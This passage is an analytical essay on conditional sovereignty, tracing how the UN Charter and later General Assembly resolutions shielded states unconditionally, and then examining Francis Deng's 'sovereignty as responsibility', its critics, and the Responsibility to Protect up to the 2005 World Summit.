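# Conditional sovereignty: when a weak state's protection depends on how well it governs

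## Unconditional protection and what it means to make it conditional

Conditional sovereignty is any doctrine under which a state keeps some protection or status only while it meets a standard of conduct or capacity. It departs from the international law that took shape after the Second World War, which gave a government that controlled only its capital the same right to be left alone as one that ran its country well. From the 1990s, as civil wars spread in poor countries, diplomats and scholars proposed exceptions. Some wanted a state's protection from intervention to depend on how it treats its people. Others wanted its recognition, or its control over its own courts and budget, to depend on how well it governs. The proposals matter most to weak states because strong states can usually keep outsiders away regardless of the law.

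### Three kinds of sovereignty

"Sovereignty" has several meanings, and a state can be sovereign in one sense but not another. In *The Hole in the Whole*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2004) distinguishes three. International legal sovereignty is recognition as a state by other states, which brings the right to make treaties. Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside authority over a state's internal affairs. It is named after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, but Krasner prefers "Vattelian" because the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel first spelled out the principle a century later. Domestic sovereignty concerns how institutions govern a state within its borders, and how effectively.

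A state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. From the 1950s until the 1970s, the People's Republic of China governed its territory and kept outsiders out of its internal affairs, but much of the world did not recognize it. Soviet Ukraine, by contrast, had a seat and a vote at the United Nations while Moscow controlled its government.

Two of the three kinds of sovereignty have a basic rule, according to Krasner: states should recognise legally independent territories, and they should not intervene in each other's internal affairs. He finds no rule for domestic sovereignty, only an ideal of security, prosperity and justice that many countries fall far short of. Doctrines of conditional sovereignty are meant to supply the missing rule and to enforce it by making recognition or freedom from intervention depend on how well a state governs.

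### The rule after 1945

Three provisions of the United Nations Charter of 1945 protect states from one another and from the organisation itself. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against the territory or political independence of "any state", and sets no condition on how that state governs. Article 2(7) keeps the United Nations out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That chapter allows the Security Council, the fifteen-state body responsible for peace and security, to impose sanctions or use force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Bad government is not one of these grounds, but the Charter does not define a threat to the peace and leaves the finding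 to the Council.

All this protected existing states. For colonies, the Charter asked the administering powers to develop self-government, but those powers could always reply that a territory was not ready. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), usually cited as Resolution 1514, rejected that argument. It stated that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", and it called on the administering powers to transfer all authority "without any conditions or reservations".

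The objections raised in the debate show what the Assembly was rejecting. The United Nations yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records that 43 African and Asian states sponsored the resolution, which passed by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including the United Kingdom, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. The British delegate accepted that colonialism was out of date but argued that circumstances differed. Britain administered 29 territories with fewer than a million people each, 14 of them with fewer than 100,000, and the delegate said their inhabitants had to think carefully about what form of independence would suit them. Australia, which also abstained, pointed to the physical difficulties of eastern New Guinea. The American delegate said that ending the old order was not enough without planning for what would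 replace it.

These were serious points, since a state without trained officials or revenue may fail the people it is supposed to free. The sponsors replied that progress under the existing arrangements had been slow and that large areas remained under colonial rule, but they did not insist on a timetable. The Assembly removed the test of readiness without setting a date, and voted down a Soviet amendment that would have made the end of 1961 the deadline for independence everywhere.

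Ten years later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (Resolution 2625, 1970) stated the general rule in its widest form. Under it, no state or group of states may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever", and no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. States have equal rights and duties "notwithstanding differences of an economic, social, political or other nature", a phrase that covers both poverty and bad government.

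One passage of Resolution 2625, however, includes a standard of government. It protects the territorial unity of states against claims of self-determination, and describes those states as "possessed of a government representing the whole people", without distinction of race, creed or colour. The resolution does not specify what a state loses if its government represents only some of its people.

General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so neither declaration bound states by its own force. The International Court of Justice gave the rule a firmer legal basis in 1986, in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. A reservation that the United States had attached to its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the Court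 from applying the Charter as a treaty, so it applied customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them as law. By twelve votes to three, it held that the United States had broken a customary duty of non-intervention by training, arming and financing the contras.

### Why the rule ignored performance

The experience of the states that wrote it is part of the explanation. Before 1945 European powers had used tests of fitness to decide which peoples counted as full members of international society, and the majority in the Assembly of 1960 included many countries that had failed those tests.

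Another problem was that international politics has no final authority to decide whether a government is bad enough to forfeit its protection, and states are very unequal. Krasner notes that in the late 1990s the government of Sierra Leone had less than a tenth of the revenue of Palo Alto, a Californian city of 59,000 people. He also cites a count by the political scientist John Owen of 198 forcible interventions to change another country's domestic regime between 1555 and 2000. The interveners acted mainly for their own security, which they pursued by installing governments like their own. Permission to act against bad governments would in practice have gone to the states able to intervene, which had a long record of doing so in their own interest. Resolution 2625 also states that intervention of any kind creates situations that threaten peace.

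In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, the political scientist Robert Jackson (1987) called many of the new states, particularly in Africa, "quasi-states". They had negative sovereignty, an external right to independence, but had not shown much positive sovereignty, the internal capacity for effective and civil government. Statehood had once depended on an empirical standard, whether a government was in control, but now depended only on a juridical one, whether the territory had a right to independence. Jackson thought the rules now "arguably favor the weak" for the first time in modern international history.

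These rules favoured weak states more on paper than in practice. Krasner calls a rule that lasts for centuries while states keep breaking it "organized hypocrisy", and he gives Cold War examples from both sides, such as the Soviet intervention in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The protection was therefore unconditional only in law. A weak state could not count on strong states to honour it, but it could call an intervention a violation, as Nicaragua did, without first proving that it governed well.

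### The complaint against it

A government that massacres its own population can invoke the same protection from intervention as one that feeds and schools it. The Charter lists respect for human rights among the purposes of the United Nations, and Resolution 1514 grounds independence in the rights of peoples, but in practice it is governments that invoke non-intervention. If independence is meant to let a people determine its own future, it is hard to see why a regime that kills or enslaves that people should be able to use their independence as a defence.

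The legal scholar Fernando Tesón (1987) made a version of this complaint about the Nicaragua judgment. He argued that, whatever one thought of American help to the contras, the Court's account of how human rights, domestic jurisdiction and intervention relate was legally wrong and embodied a "backward view" of justice.

Krasner reports that the State Failure Task Force counted 136 episodes of state failure between 1955 and 1998 in countries of more than half a million people. The count included revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and what the Task Force called adverse changes of regime. The share of countries in failure rose from about 5 percent in the mid-1950s to over 20 percent in the 1990s. These figures show how often the law protected governments that could not protect their people or were themselves doing the killing. They do not show that non-intervention caused the failures,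 because the same decades added dozens of new and poor states to the count. Neighbouring states also suffered when wars crossed borders or terrorist networks settled in territory that no government controlled.

Defenders of the rule can accept all of this. They argue that an exception would do more harm than the abuses it was meant to stop, and the strength of that argument depends on the exception.

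### The parts of a condition

Any condition on a state's protection has five parts. The standard is what the state must do or be. The threshold is the level of failure at which it loses something. The assessor decides whether it has reached that level, the consequence is what it loses, and the way back is how it recovers what it lost.

The Charter itself contains small conditions that show how these parts work. Under Article 19, a member that falls two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. The standard is payment and the threshold is a sum anyone can check, so the assessor has little room for favouritism. The member regains its vote when it pays. The Assembly may also let a member in arrears keep its vote if it accepts that the member could not help falling behind, so the rule distinguishes inability to pay from refusal.

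The terms for expulsion under Article 6 are much looser. The standard is the Charter's principles, and the threshold is that a member has "persistently violated" them, a phrase governments can argue over indefinitely. The General Assembly decides, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Those five can therefore block their own expulsion, even though Article 6 formally applies to every member. Article 6 also sets out no way back. An expelled state would presumably have to reapply under Article 4 and satisfy the organisation that it is "able and willing" to carry out its obligations.

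A looser threshold leaves more to the assessor's judgment. It also matters whether the standard concerns conduct or capacity. Any government can refrain from murdering its citizens, but running honest courts or policing a remote province takes money and trained people, so a poor state can fail a standard of capacity without having done anything wrong.

### What a state can lose

The consequence needs taking apart further, because writers on conditional sovereignty use the one phrase for losses of very different weight.

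Freedom from criticism is the least serious of these to lose, and the Charter never gave states much of it. Under Article 10, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, including human rights. Freedom from coercion, meaning force and sanctions, is the core of what Articles 2(4) and 2(7) protect. A state can also lose powers of government when outsiders take over decisions its own officials would normally make, such as whom to arrest or how to spend public money. Recognition as a state is what Krasner calls international legal sovereignty. Outsiders can withhold it from a new state fairly easily, but they find it hard to take back once granted.

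A state can suffer one of these losses without first suffering the others. For example, foreign aircraft may bomb a state that keeps all its powers of government and its seat at the United Nations. Another state may hand part of its justice system to foreigners even though no one has threatened it.

The doctrines that appeared from the 1990s differ in what they put at risk. Sovereignty as responsibility is the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng's view that sovereignty consists of duties towards a population. The Responsibility to Protect is a 2005 UN commitment on genocide and three other kinds of mass atrocity. Conditional recognition makes other states' acceptance of a new state depend on promises or performance. Earned sovereignty is a staged form of conditional recognition, in which a territory gains powers or status as it meets set standards. Shared sovereignty, the reform that Krasner favours,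 gives outsiders authority inside a state's institutions with its government's agreement. Neotrusteeship is temporary rule of a broken state by a mix of foreign powers, international bodies and local institutions. The table shows what each doctrine puts at risk according to its own terms, though practice has sometimes gone further.

| Doctrine | Freedom from criticism | Freedom from coercion | Powers of government | Recognition as a state |
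|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty as responsibility | Yes | Yes, in extreme cases | Not directly | No |
| Responsibility to Protect | Yes | Yes, through the Security Council | Not directly | No |
| Conditional recognition | Yes | No | Some, where outsiders supervise promises | Yes, until granted |
| Earned sovereignty | Yes | No | Yes, held back in stages | Yes, until the last stage |
| Shared sovereignty | Yes | No | Some, by agreement | No |
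| Neotrusteeship | Yes | Often, since foreign troops keep order | Most, for a time | Usually not |

In *Something to do with states*, the legal scholar Gerry Simpson sees little of this as new. He places "earned" and "conditional" sovereignty in the same tradition as the "incomplete sovereignties" of nineteenth-century jurists, and describes a sovereign equality that is "retractable even when statehood itself is acquired".

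### Why aid conditions are different

Lenders such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have long attached conditions to their money, and borrowers have complained that this infringes their sovereignty. The conditions do limit borrowers' choices, and John Ciorciari, in *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, grants that they are sometimes so tight that lenders and their advisers in effect dictate policy. But he endorses William Brown's view that such conditions affect "policy autonomy but not the right to rule". The lender acquires no formal authority to govern. Krasner likewise treats aid for better governance as fully consistent with conventional sovereignty.

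Conditions on a loan differ from conditions on sovereignty in what a government loses if it refuses or fails to meet them. If a government turns down a loan, it goes without money it had no prior right to, but its officials still govern, other states still recognise it, and nobody gains permission to use force against it. A government that fails a condition on its sovereignty loses something it already held, or that other states hold as a matter of course.

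American threats against Italy in 1948 illustrate both sides of this distinction. American officials feared that the communists would win that year's election. They signaled that they would withdraw aid if that happened and, according to Krasner, even threatened military action. Withdrawing aid would have left an Italian government poorer but still entitled to rule. The military threat was aimed at Italy's political independence, which Article 2(4) protects no matter who wins an election.

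The distinction between hard bargaining and coercion is less clear when economic pressure goes beyond withholding a gift. Resolution 2625 prohibits economic coercion but does not define when a hard bargain becomes coercive. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the 1985 American trade embargo breached the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty, but its formal findings do not list the embargo among the violations of non-intervention. A government close to bankruptcy may feel that it cannot refuse a lender's terms, and much of the resentment that Ciorciari describes comes from this.

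## Sovereignty as responsibility

The idea of sovereignty as responsibility began with internally displaced people, whom the rule of non-intervention left without a protector. They have fled war, persecution or disaster without crossing a border. If they had crossed one, they would be refugees, protected under a 1951 convention and helped by a UN agency. In a text published by Brookings (2016), Deng calls this an irony because refugees have at least got further from the danger. Internally displaced people must rely on their own government, which in a civil war may have driven them out.

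Deng writes in *Divided Nations* (2007) that the first count of displaced people, in 1982, found 1.2 million, and that by 1992 there were 24 million. In July 1992 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, made Deng, a lawyer and former Sudanese minister, his representative on the problem, a post Deng held until 2004. Aid organisations that could not reach displaced people had pressed for action, and some proposals even called for a "world court" for displaced people's rights. But states worried about their sovereignty would accept only a weak post, whose holder would study the law and consult governments. Deng also reports that Western governments were interested partly because they gained little from taking in refugees once the Cold War ended, and hoped that people who got help at home would not seek asylum abroad.

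Deng therefore needed an argument that a suspicious government would listen to, and he already had one from a project on African wars that he had led at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The project concluded that as wars became internal, preventing and resolving them became primarily the job of governments. Its last volume, *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (1996), by Deng, Kimaro and colleagues, presents the state as accountable to "both domestic and external constituencies". Deng opened his meetings with officials by explaining this view of sovereignty, and only then brought up the displaced people in their country.

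### The argument

Deng did not number his premises, but his writings support this reconstruction:

1. Sovereignty exists for the sake of the people who live under it. It consists in a state's duty to protect them and provide for their general welfare.
2. Whoever has a duty must answer for it. A state answers to its own population and also to other states.
3. Some people cannot hold their government to account, because it excludes or persecutes them.
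4. Outsiders have the leverage that these people lack. Regional organisations stand behind the state, and the wider international community is the guarantor of last resort.
5. A government that lacks the means to protect its people should accept help, and it cannot take the help while rejecting concern for those people's rights.
6. If a state fails its people, through lack of capacity or lack of will, and keeps help out, outsiders have a right and a responsibility to intervene. They should start with persuasion and go further only in extreme cases.

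The standard in premise 1 is broad. The minimum standards in the 1996 book include "basic health services, food, shelter, physical security, and other essentials" (quoted in Getachew, *The limits of sovereignty as responsibility*, 2018). In the book's assessment, South Africa in the 1990s and Ghana since 1980 had made impressive gains, while Rwanda, Somalia, Liberia, Nigeria and Sudan had failed. Much of the standard tests a state's capacity rather than its conduct. Deng accepts that many governments could not protect their displaced people even if they wanted to, so he puts great weight on assistance.

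Premise 5 is Deng's cleverest step. A government that asks for food on behalf of its people has already conceded that their welfare concerns outsiders, so it can hardly object when those outsiders ask whether the same people are safe. But this argument does not work against a government that wants no help or would rather let those people go hungry. Deng needs premise 6 for those cases, and it is much less precise. He lists inability and unwillingness together, does not say how severe a failure must be to justify going beyond persuasion, and names no body to decide when a state has reached that point. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who is sympathetic to the doctrine, recognizes this gap and asks the international community to specify which failures justify armed intervention and who has the authority to find that they have occurred (Etzioni 2016).

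### What a failing state loses

In an earlier essay, Etzioni read the 1996 book as holding that governments which fail their people "forfeit their sovereignty". Deng quotes the passage at length in *Divided Nations* without objecting. He had used similar language in a 1993 book, where he mentioned a possible need for "overriding" or "forfeiting" sovereignty and added that people could now at least discuss "transcending" it, as Mares reports in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics* (2024).

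Most of the textual evidence points to a smaller loss. When Deng himself states the consequence, he says that outsiders may intervene. He does not propose that a failing state should lose its recognition, its seat at the United Nations or its power to make treaties. He wants outsiders to talk about human rights with rebels, who often control large territories, but he insists that such talks confer no recognition or legitimacy. A government therefore keeps its title even where it has lost control. The 1996 book, in a line that Mares quotes, calls for sovereignty to be "put to work and reaffirmed" until somebody finds a replacement. Even in the best-known sentence of the 2001 commission report on the Responsibility to Protect, which two of Deng's colleagues thought he could have written, only "the principle of non-interference" gives way.

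On the better reading, Deng makes only a state's immunity from outside action conditional and leaves the rest of its sovereignty in place. Etzioni's 2016 essay describes the condition the same way. Abandoning a duty doesn't end it. A government that has abandoned its displaced citizens still owes them protection, just as a debtor who defaults still owes the money. Talk of forfeiture keeps coming back because premise 1 equates sovereignty with the duty to protect, so a state that abandons the duty seems to have no sovereignty left. The narrower reading also suits Deng's purpose, since he wanted governments to take these people back as citizens. It gives a government an easy way to recover its immunity, by letting help in and resuming its duties.

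### The displaced as a test case

On his missions Deng asked displaced people what message he should take to their leaders. In a Latin American country they told him that those were not their leaders, and that the government saw them as criminals whose only crime was poverty. In an African country a UN official told the prime minister that the UN was short of money for refugees because it also had to help "your people". The prime minister replied, "Those are not my people", and complained that the food was killing his soldiers.

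Deng's anecdotes don't name the countries, but they illustrate premise 3. A displaced minority lacks votes and lawyers, and its government may also see it as part of the enemy and use its sovereignty to keep out anyone who would help. *In the vacuum of sovereignty* (Deng, 2003) calls the expectation that states will protect their own displaced people "for the most part, a myth". Displaced people also die at far higher rates than their fellow citizens, sometimes fifty times as high.

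Premise 4 requires that outsiders be able to supply the missing accountability, which has to be judged by results. Deng's main achievement was the *Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement* of 1998. A team of lawyers drew them from existing human rights, humanitarian and refugee law. Deng chose not to ask states to adopt them, because negotiations would have been slow and might have reopened rights that states had already accepted. Some governments complained that principles governments had not drafted could have no real standing. In 2000 Egypt forced a vote on a General Assembly resolution that mentioned them, which passed by 118 to none, with thirty abstentions. Angola based its resettlement rules on the Principles, Uganda drew on them for a national policy, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited them in two decisions.

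Physical safety improved much less. In *Response to Deng*, published in the same journal, Tonderai Chikuhwa (2007) grants that displaced people were getting more food and shelter, but finds no comparable progress against killing, rape and the recruitment of children in the camps. The UN's humanitarian office estimated that in at least twelve countries, six million displaced people received no assistance or protection from their governments. Deng was encouraged that no official had ever told him a government's irresponsibility was none of his business. Chikuhwa replies that some governments profess support for human rights while their forces commit the abuses, and he wants diplomacy backed by sanctions. He also thinks Deng paid too little attention to armed groups, which control the lives of many displaced people and have no standing at the UN to protect.

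So the leverage in premise 4 did have an effect, but more on laws and relief convoys than on soldiers. This is awkward for Deng's argument, because displaced people most lack protection from soldiers, and premise 1 puts that protection first.

### Whom a government answers to

Philip Cunliffe, a scholar of international relations, attacks premise 2 in *Dangerous duties* (2010). He is mainly criticising a later version of the doctrine by the jurist Louise Arbour, but his argument applies to Deng as well. He denies that a state can answer to outsiders without answering less to its own people. Once foreigners judge whether a government is legitimate, he argues, its people are no longer the only judges, and states become responsible "for their people rather than to their people". He compares the change to losing the presumption of innocence, because defenders of humanitarian intervention once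 had to justify an exception to the rule, but now the target state must explain why it deserves to be left alone. Etzioni, though sympathetic, conceded a "democratic deficit" here.

Deng has a good answer for the people he cared about most, because displaced villagers whose prime minister disowns them have no accountability at home to lose. An outside standard can also support domestic control, as when Colombia's judges cited the Guiding Principles, an international text, to hold their own government to account. The objection is stronger where citizens can already remove their rulers. A government there that depends on foreign approval has a reason to please foreigners even when its citizens want something else, and premise 3 does not justify this, because those citizens can speak for themselves.

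Cunliffe also argues, against premises 4 and 6, that a person can claim a duty only from a particular agent, and "the international community" is not one. No particular state is obliged to act when another fails its people, so strong states will act when it suits them. Deng's experience supports this. He found no political will to create an agency for displaced people, and the United Nations split the work among existing bodies, which left gaps, the worst of them in protection. Displaced people could read in the Principles what everyone owed them, but they had no particular agent to claim it from.

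### Protection and self-government

Getachew, a political theorist, criticizes premise 1. In her view, defining sovereignty by protection turns the state into an instrument. Whoever protects people best should then rule, and the doctrine itself gives no reason to refuse a foreign agency or a private company that could do the job better. The definition leaves out people's claim to govern themselves even when someone else would govern them more safely. The General Assembly upheld that claim in 1960, when it refused to let unpreparedness delay independence. She also objects to the word "population", which, in a line quoted by Mares, makes people "passive recipients of the state or international community", managed by others, rather than citizens who take part in politics.

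The charge fits premise 1 as it stands, but Deng's fuller account of a state's duties goes beyond safety to include fair distribution of wealth and services, and equal citizenship regardless of race, religion or culture. He wanted outsiders to see displaced people as "citizens with rights", and the Guiding Principles were translated into more than thirty languages partly so that displaced people could make demands on their governments. The word "population" also has an advantage. Mares points out that a government can strip people of citizenship and then deny that it owes them anything, but a duty towards everyone on the territory would still cover them.

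This defence has a drawback, however. If the standard covers only survival, Getachew is right that it leaves out self-government. If it also covers the distribution of power and wealth, outsiders have far more to judge, and almost every state will fail on something. Deng never chose between the two. He did not have to in a diplomat's opening remarks, but he would have to if anyone used the standard to decide which states to coerce.

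Mahmood Mamdani, a scholar of colonialism and its aftermath in Africa, disputes the move from premise 3 to premise 4. He would not deny that some people are powerless against their governments, but he objects, in words Mares quotes, that the humanitarian order which then steps in "turns citizens into wards", whose guardians decide what is good for them. Colonial powers also claimed to be rescuing the victims of native tyrants, and Mamdani sees the same reasoning in modern intervention. He adds that outsiders who treat one side in a civil war as criminals can wreck a political settlement. His example is the International Criminal Court's rejection of an agreement between Uganda and the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group.

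Deng nearly agrees with him on this last point. When the same court indicted Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, Deng wrote that punishing those responsible for the killing in the south would have worked against the peace agreement there, and that punishment would also work against peace in Darfur. They still disagree sharply about guardianship. Deng writes that displaced people "have little capacity to hold their national authorities accountable" and that only outsiders have the clout to do it. This is hard to dispute as a description of a camp in the middle of a war. But the six premises include no way to return that power to the people in the camp, so a protector could hold it indefinitely and become their guardian.

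### Mares's reply

Mares, a political theorist at Princeton, thinks these critics are wrong about both the idea's origin and its purpose. They treat Deng as a fellow of a Washington institute who wrote in the 1990s. Mares goes back to Deng's earlier work as an anthropologist of the Dinka, a people of southern Sudan. Deng's father was a Dinka chief who concentrated power in himself with the approval of British officials. The British ruled the south through such chiefs and did little to prepare it for a modern state. When Sudanese officials replaced the British, southerners received four junior posts out of 800. By 1972, twenty years before the UN appointed him, Deng was writing about southerners displaced inside Sudan.

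On this account, Deng's target was the independent state that had inherited colonial methods. It concentrated power in the capital, treated one group's identity as the nation's and used strict sovereignty to shut out complaints. The first dispute in such a state is over who the people are, which complicates Cunliffe and Getachew's appeal to self-government by the people. Idi Amin expelled Uganda's South Asians as a leftover of colonialism, and Myanmar has treated the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in the same way. Deng saw measures that critics take for foreign tutelage, such as help in building state institutions, as a way to handle these conflicts without war.

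Mares also shows that others in Africa shared Deng's view. About 500 people, including several heads of state, met in Kampala in 1991 and produced a document that tied security to "the responsible exercise of state sovereignty". The African Union replaced an organisation built on non-intervention, and its founding act gives it a right to intervene in its member states. Those members were mostly weak states, and they accepted a condition on their own immunity from intervention, to be judged by their own organisation.

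That refutes the claim that the doctrine was simply a Western imposition. It also weakens the charge that Deng wanted to take politics out of these conflicts, since he thought relief without a political settlement was useless in the long run. Even so, Mares simplifies the history. Deng admits that African contributions to the Guiding Principles "could and should have been stronger". The experts who drafted them worked mainly from Washington and Vienna, and Western governments had their own reasons for keeping displaced people at home. Mares also plays down armed force in the doctrine. Deng clearly preferred persuasion, but he wrote of a right to intervene and never limited it to peaceful means.

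The larger difficulty is that an idea's origin does not determine who will use it. Getachew anticipates this kind of defence, arguing that the principle gives authority to bodies such as the Security Council, whatever its first author intended. Mares rightly replies that armed intervention is only one of the doctrine's many possible uses. But a weak state needs to know who will choose among those uses, and Deng's African sources help with that only if an African body makes the decision. Mares therefore answers most of the objection about the doctrine's origin and a fair part of the objection about self-government, but he barely addresses Cunliffe's point about unassigned duties.

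### Where nobody clearly governs

All six premises assume that there is a state to hold responsible. Deng has since come to question that assumption. In *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?*, Deng and Maiwen Ngalueth start from Abyei, their home territory, which Sudan and South Sudan both claim. Abyei has three rival administrations: one appointed by South Sudan, one appointed by Sudan's government in Port Sudan, and one loyal to a competing Sudanese government in Nyala. A UN force provides what they call a "semblance" of protection, and customary leaders handle much of daily life. Telling the sovereign to do its duty doesn't help a family there while it is still disputed who the sovereign is.

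Deng and Ngalueth propose "human security as responsibility", which gives any kind of authority a duty to protect people. Governments, local councils, customary leaders, regional organisations and international missions would each have responsibilities in proportion to their power, and people would judge the legitimacy of each by how well it protects them. This repairs part of the original argument by covering the armed groups that Chikuhwa thought Deng had neglected. It also applies the standard to outsiders, so a peacekeeping force that fails to protect a village has failed in its own duty. Deng and Ngalueth also acknowledge that many former colonies fear the Responsibility to Protect could become a pretext for interference.

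They do not say who would hold a UN mission or a militia to account, or what either would lose by failing. The sanction for a state was losing its immunity, but an armed group never had any immunity in law. The new version is also more exposed to Getachew's objection than the old one. In 2007 Deng specified that talking to rebels gave them no legitimacy. If legitimacy now depends partly on providing protection and services, a militia that seizes a district and runs it competently has begun to earn some, whether or not any of its residents wanted to be ruled by it.

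## The Responsibility to Protect

Deng left open how badly a state must fail before outsiders may act against its wishes, and who decides that it has failed. Both questions became urgent in 1999, when NATO, without the Security Council's approval, bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. In 2005 every UN member accepted an answer much more cautious than the proposals that led to it.

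### Annan's two concepts of sovereignty

Kofi Annan headed UN peacekeeping during the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and was Secretary-General during the Kosovo war. In *Two concepts of sovereignty*, Annan (1999) distinguished the sovereignty of states from the sovereignty of individuals, by which he meant each person's fundamental freedom. He wrote that states were now widely understood to be "instruments at the service of their peoples".

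Annan put an awkward question to each side of the Kosovo debate without ranking the two concepts. He asked those who objected to force without the Council's approval whether a coalition ready to defend Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 should have stood by if the Council had refused or delayed its approval. He asked those who welcomed the Kosovo campaign what precedent it set, given that nobody had agreed who might invoke it or when. He was also unhappy with the response in East Timor, where hundreds of people, and probably thousands, had died before the Council authorised a force, which it did only after Indonesia had invited one.

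Annan worried about "gross and systematic violations of human rights", a phrase that could cover a government that tortures and jails its critics as well as one that massacres them. He wanted the Security Council to decide whether to use force, but warned that others would take its place if it did not defend the common interest. He also observed that the world's willingness to help varied greatly by region, and thought a commitment to intervene would keep its support only if states applied it everywhere.

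### The commission of 2001

Canada and a group of foundations answered Annan's challenge by setting up the twelve-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, chaired it. After round tables in twelve cities, from Maputo to Beijing, the members agreed unanimously on a report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001).

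The commissioners began by replacing the "right to intervene" of earlier debates, a right held by the interveners, with a "responsibility to protect", which starts from the people in danger and falls first on their own state. They also dropped the phrase "humanitarian intervention", partly because relief organisations objected strongly to calling military action "humanitarian". They admitted that the new words did not settle the old disputes, but hoped they would make agreement easier.

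Their basic principle was that if a population is suffering serious harm and its state is "unwilling or unable to halt or avert it", non-intervention "yields to the international responsibility to protect". For military force they set six criteria:

1. Just cause: large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing is happening or imminent.
2. Right intention: the interveners' main purpose is to stop or prevent human suffering.
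3. Last resort: they have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to think that lesser measures would fail.
4. Proportional means: the operation is no larger, longer or more intense than protection requires.
5. Reasonable prospects: it has a fair chance of success and is not likely to leave people worse off than inaction would.
6. Right authority: interveners must first ask the Security Council.

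The first criterion covers deliberate killing, mass starvation after a state collapses, and natural disasters in which a government is unwilling or unable to cope or to call for help. In principle, a government with no boats or helicopters could lose its protection after a flood, just as another might for shelling its own towns. The commission saw no basic moral difference between the two cases, since the victims are in equal danger. But it refused to count racial discrimination, the systematic imprisonment of opponents or a military coup as grounds for force, though sanctions might be right in those cases.

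The commissioners put no number on "large scale" and allowed force before the killing began if there was clear evidence that it was coming. The decision to use force therefore depends on the quality of the evidence, and they had no good way to ensure it. They wanted an impartial body to report on each crisis, but the obvious candidate, the International Committee of the Red Cross, flatly refused because it can work in war zones only if it stays out of political decisions. They settled for reports by UN agencies and fact-finding missions.

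The commissioners compromised on who could authorise intervention, since some wanted more freedom to act without the Security Council than others did. They called the Council the best available body and asked its permanent members not to veto rescue operations that had majority support, unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly could take up the matter in an emergency session, or a regional organisation could act and seek approval afterwards. They also warned that if the Council ignored a conscience-shocking crisis, concerned states "may not rule out other means". A government planning another intervention like the one in Kosovo could have quoted this warning in its support, although it did not quite give permission.

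### What governments accepted in 2005

A UN panel endorsed the idea in 2004 and Annan followed in 2005, but according to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, neither claimed any basis for force other than the Council's authorisation. The idea had therefore already lost its fallback, force without that authorisation, when heads of state and government put it into two paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), which the Assembly adopted without a vote.

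In paragraph 138 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome, UN member states accepted that each state must protect its populations from "genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity", and that other states should help it do so. In paragraph 139 they promised to use peaceful means to protect people from the same crimes. If those means proved inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their populations, member states were "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case. That action could include measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the use of force.

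| Part of the condition | Annan, 1999 | Commission, 2001 (for force) | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Respect for basic human rights | Protection from mass death and ethnic cleansing, whatever the cause | Protection from four crimes |
| Threshold | "Gross and systematic" violations | Large-scale harm, actual or imminent, that the state will not or cannot stop | "Manifestly failing", with peaceful means inadequate |
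| Assessor | The Council, if it does its job | The Council, then the Assembly or a regional body | The Council, case by case |
| Consequence | Intervention, with force if necessary | Military intervention | Collective action, including force |
| Way back | Not stated | Return of any occupied territory to its sovereign | Not stated |

The leaders left out the commission's criteria for using force and its request for restraint in using the veto. They also dropped natural disasters and famine as separate grounds, so the text covers a government that cannot cope with a cyclone only if its conduct also amounts to one of the four crimes.

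In one respect, however, the list of crimes is wider than the commission's grounds for force. The leaders narrowed the subject from human suffering in general to certain crimes, but they dropped the requirement that people be dying in large numbers. Crimes against humanity include persecution, apartheid and unlawful imprisonment when these form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a war crime can have a single victim. A government that locked up its opponents on a massive scale might therefore meet the 2005 standard without meeting the commission's 2001 test.

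Poor government alone falls far short of the threshold for international action under the Responsibility to Protect. A government can rig elections, lose half its revenue to theft and leave its clinics without medicine, and still commit none of the four crimes the doctrine covers. The doctrine leaves out much of the broader standard that Deng and his colleagues set in 1996.

A state's capacity still matters in one way. "Manifestly failing", which replaced "unwilling or unable", covers states that fail for any reason. A government that fights hard to stop a rebel army from massacring villagers, and loses, is failing to protect them, as is one that arms the killers. The leaders softened this by promising to help states build capacity before a crisis. UN officials later called this help the second of three "pillars", after the state's own duty and before collective action. Edward Luck, the UN's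 first special adviser on the principle, complained in a paper for the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, that the second pillar was "too often neglected".

### Whether the text makes sovereignty conditional

Under a strict condition, a state would lose its protection if it failed to meet the condition and keep it otherwise. The 2005 World Summit Outcome guarantees neither result.

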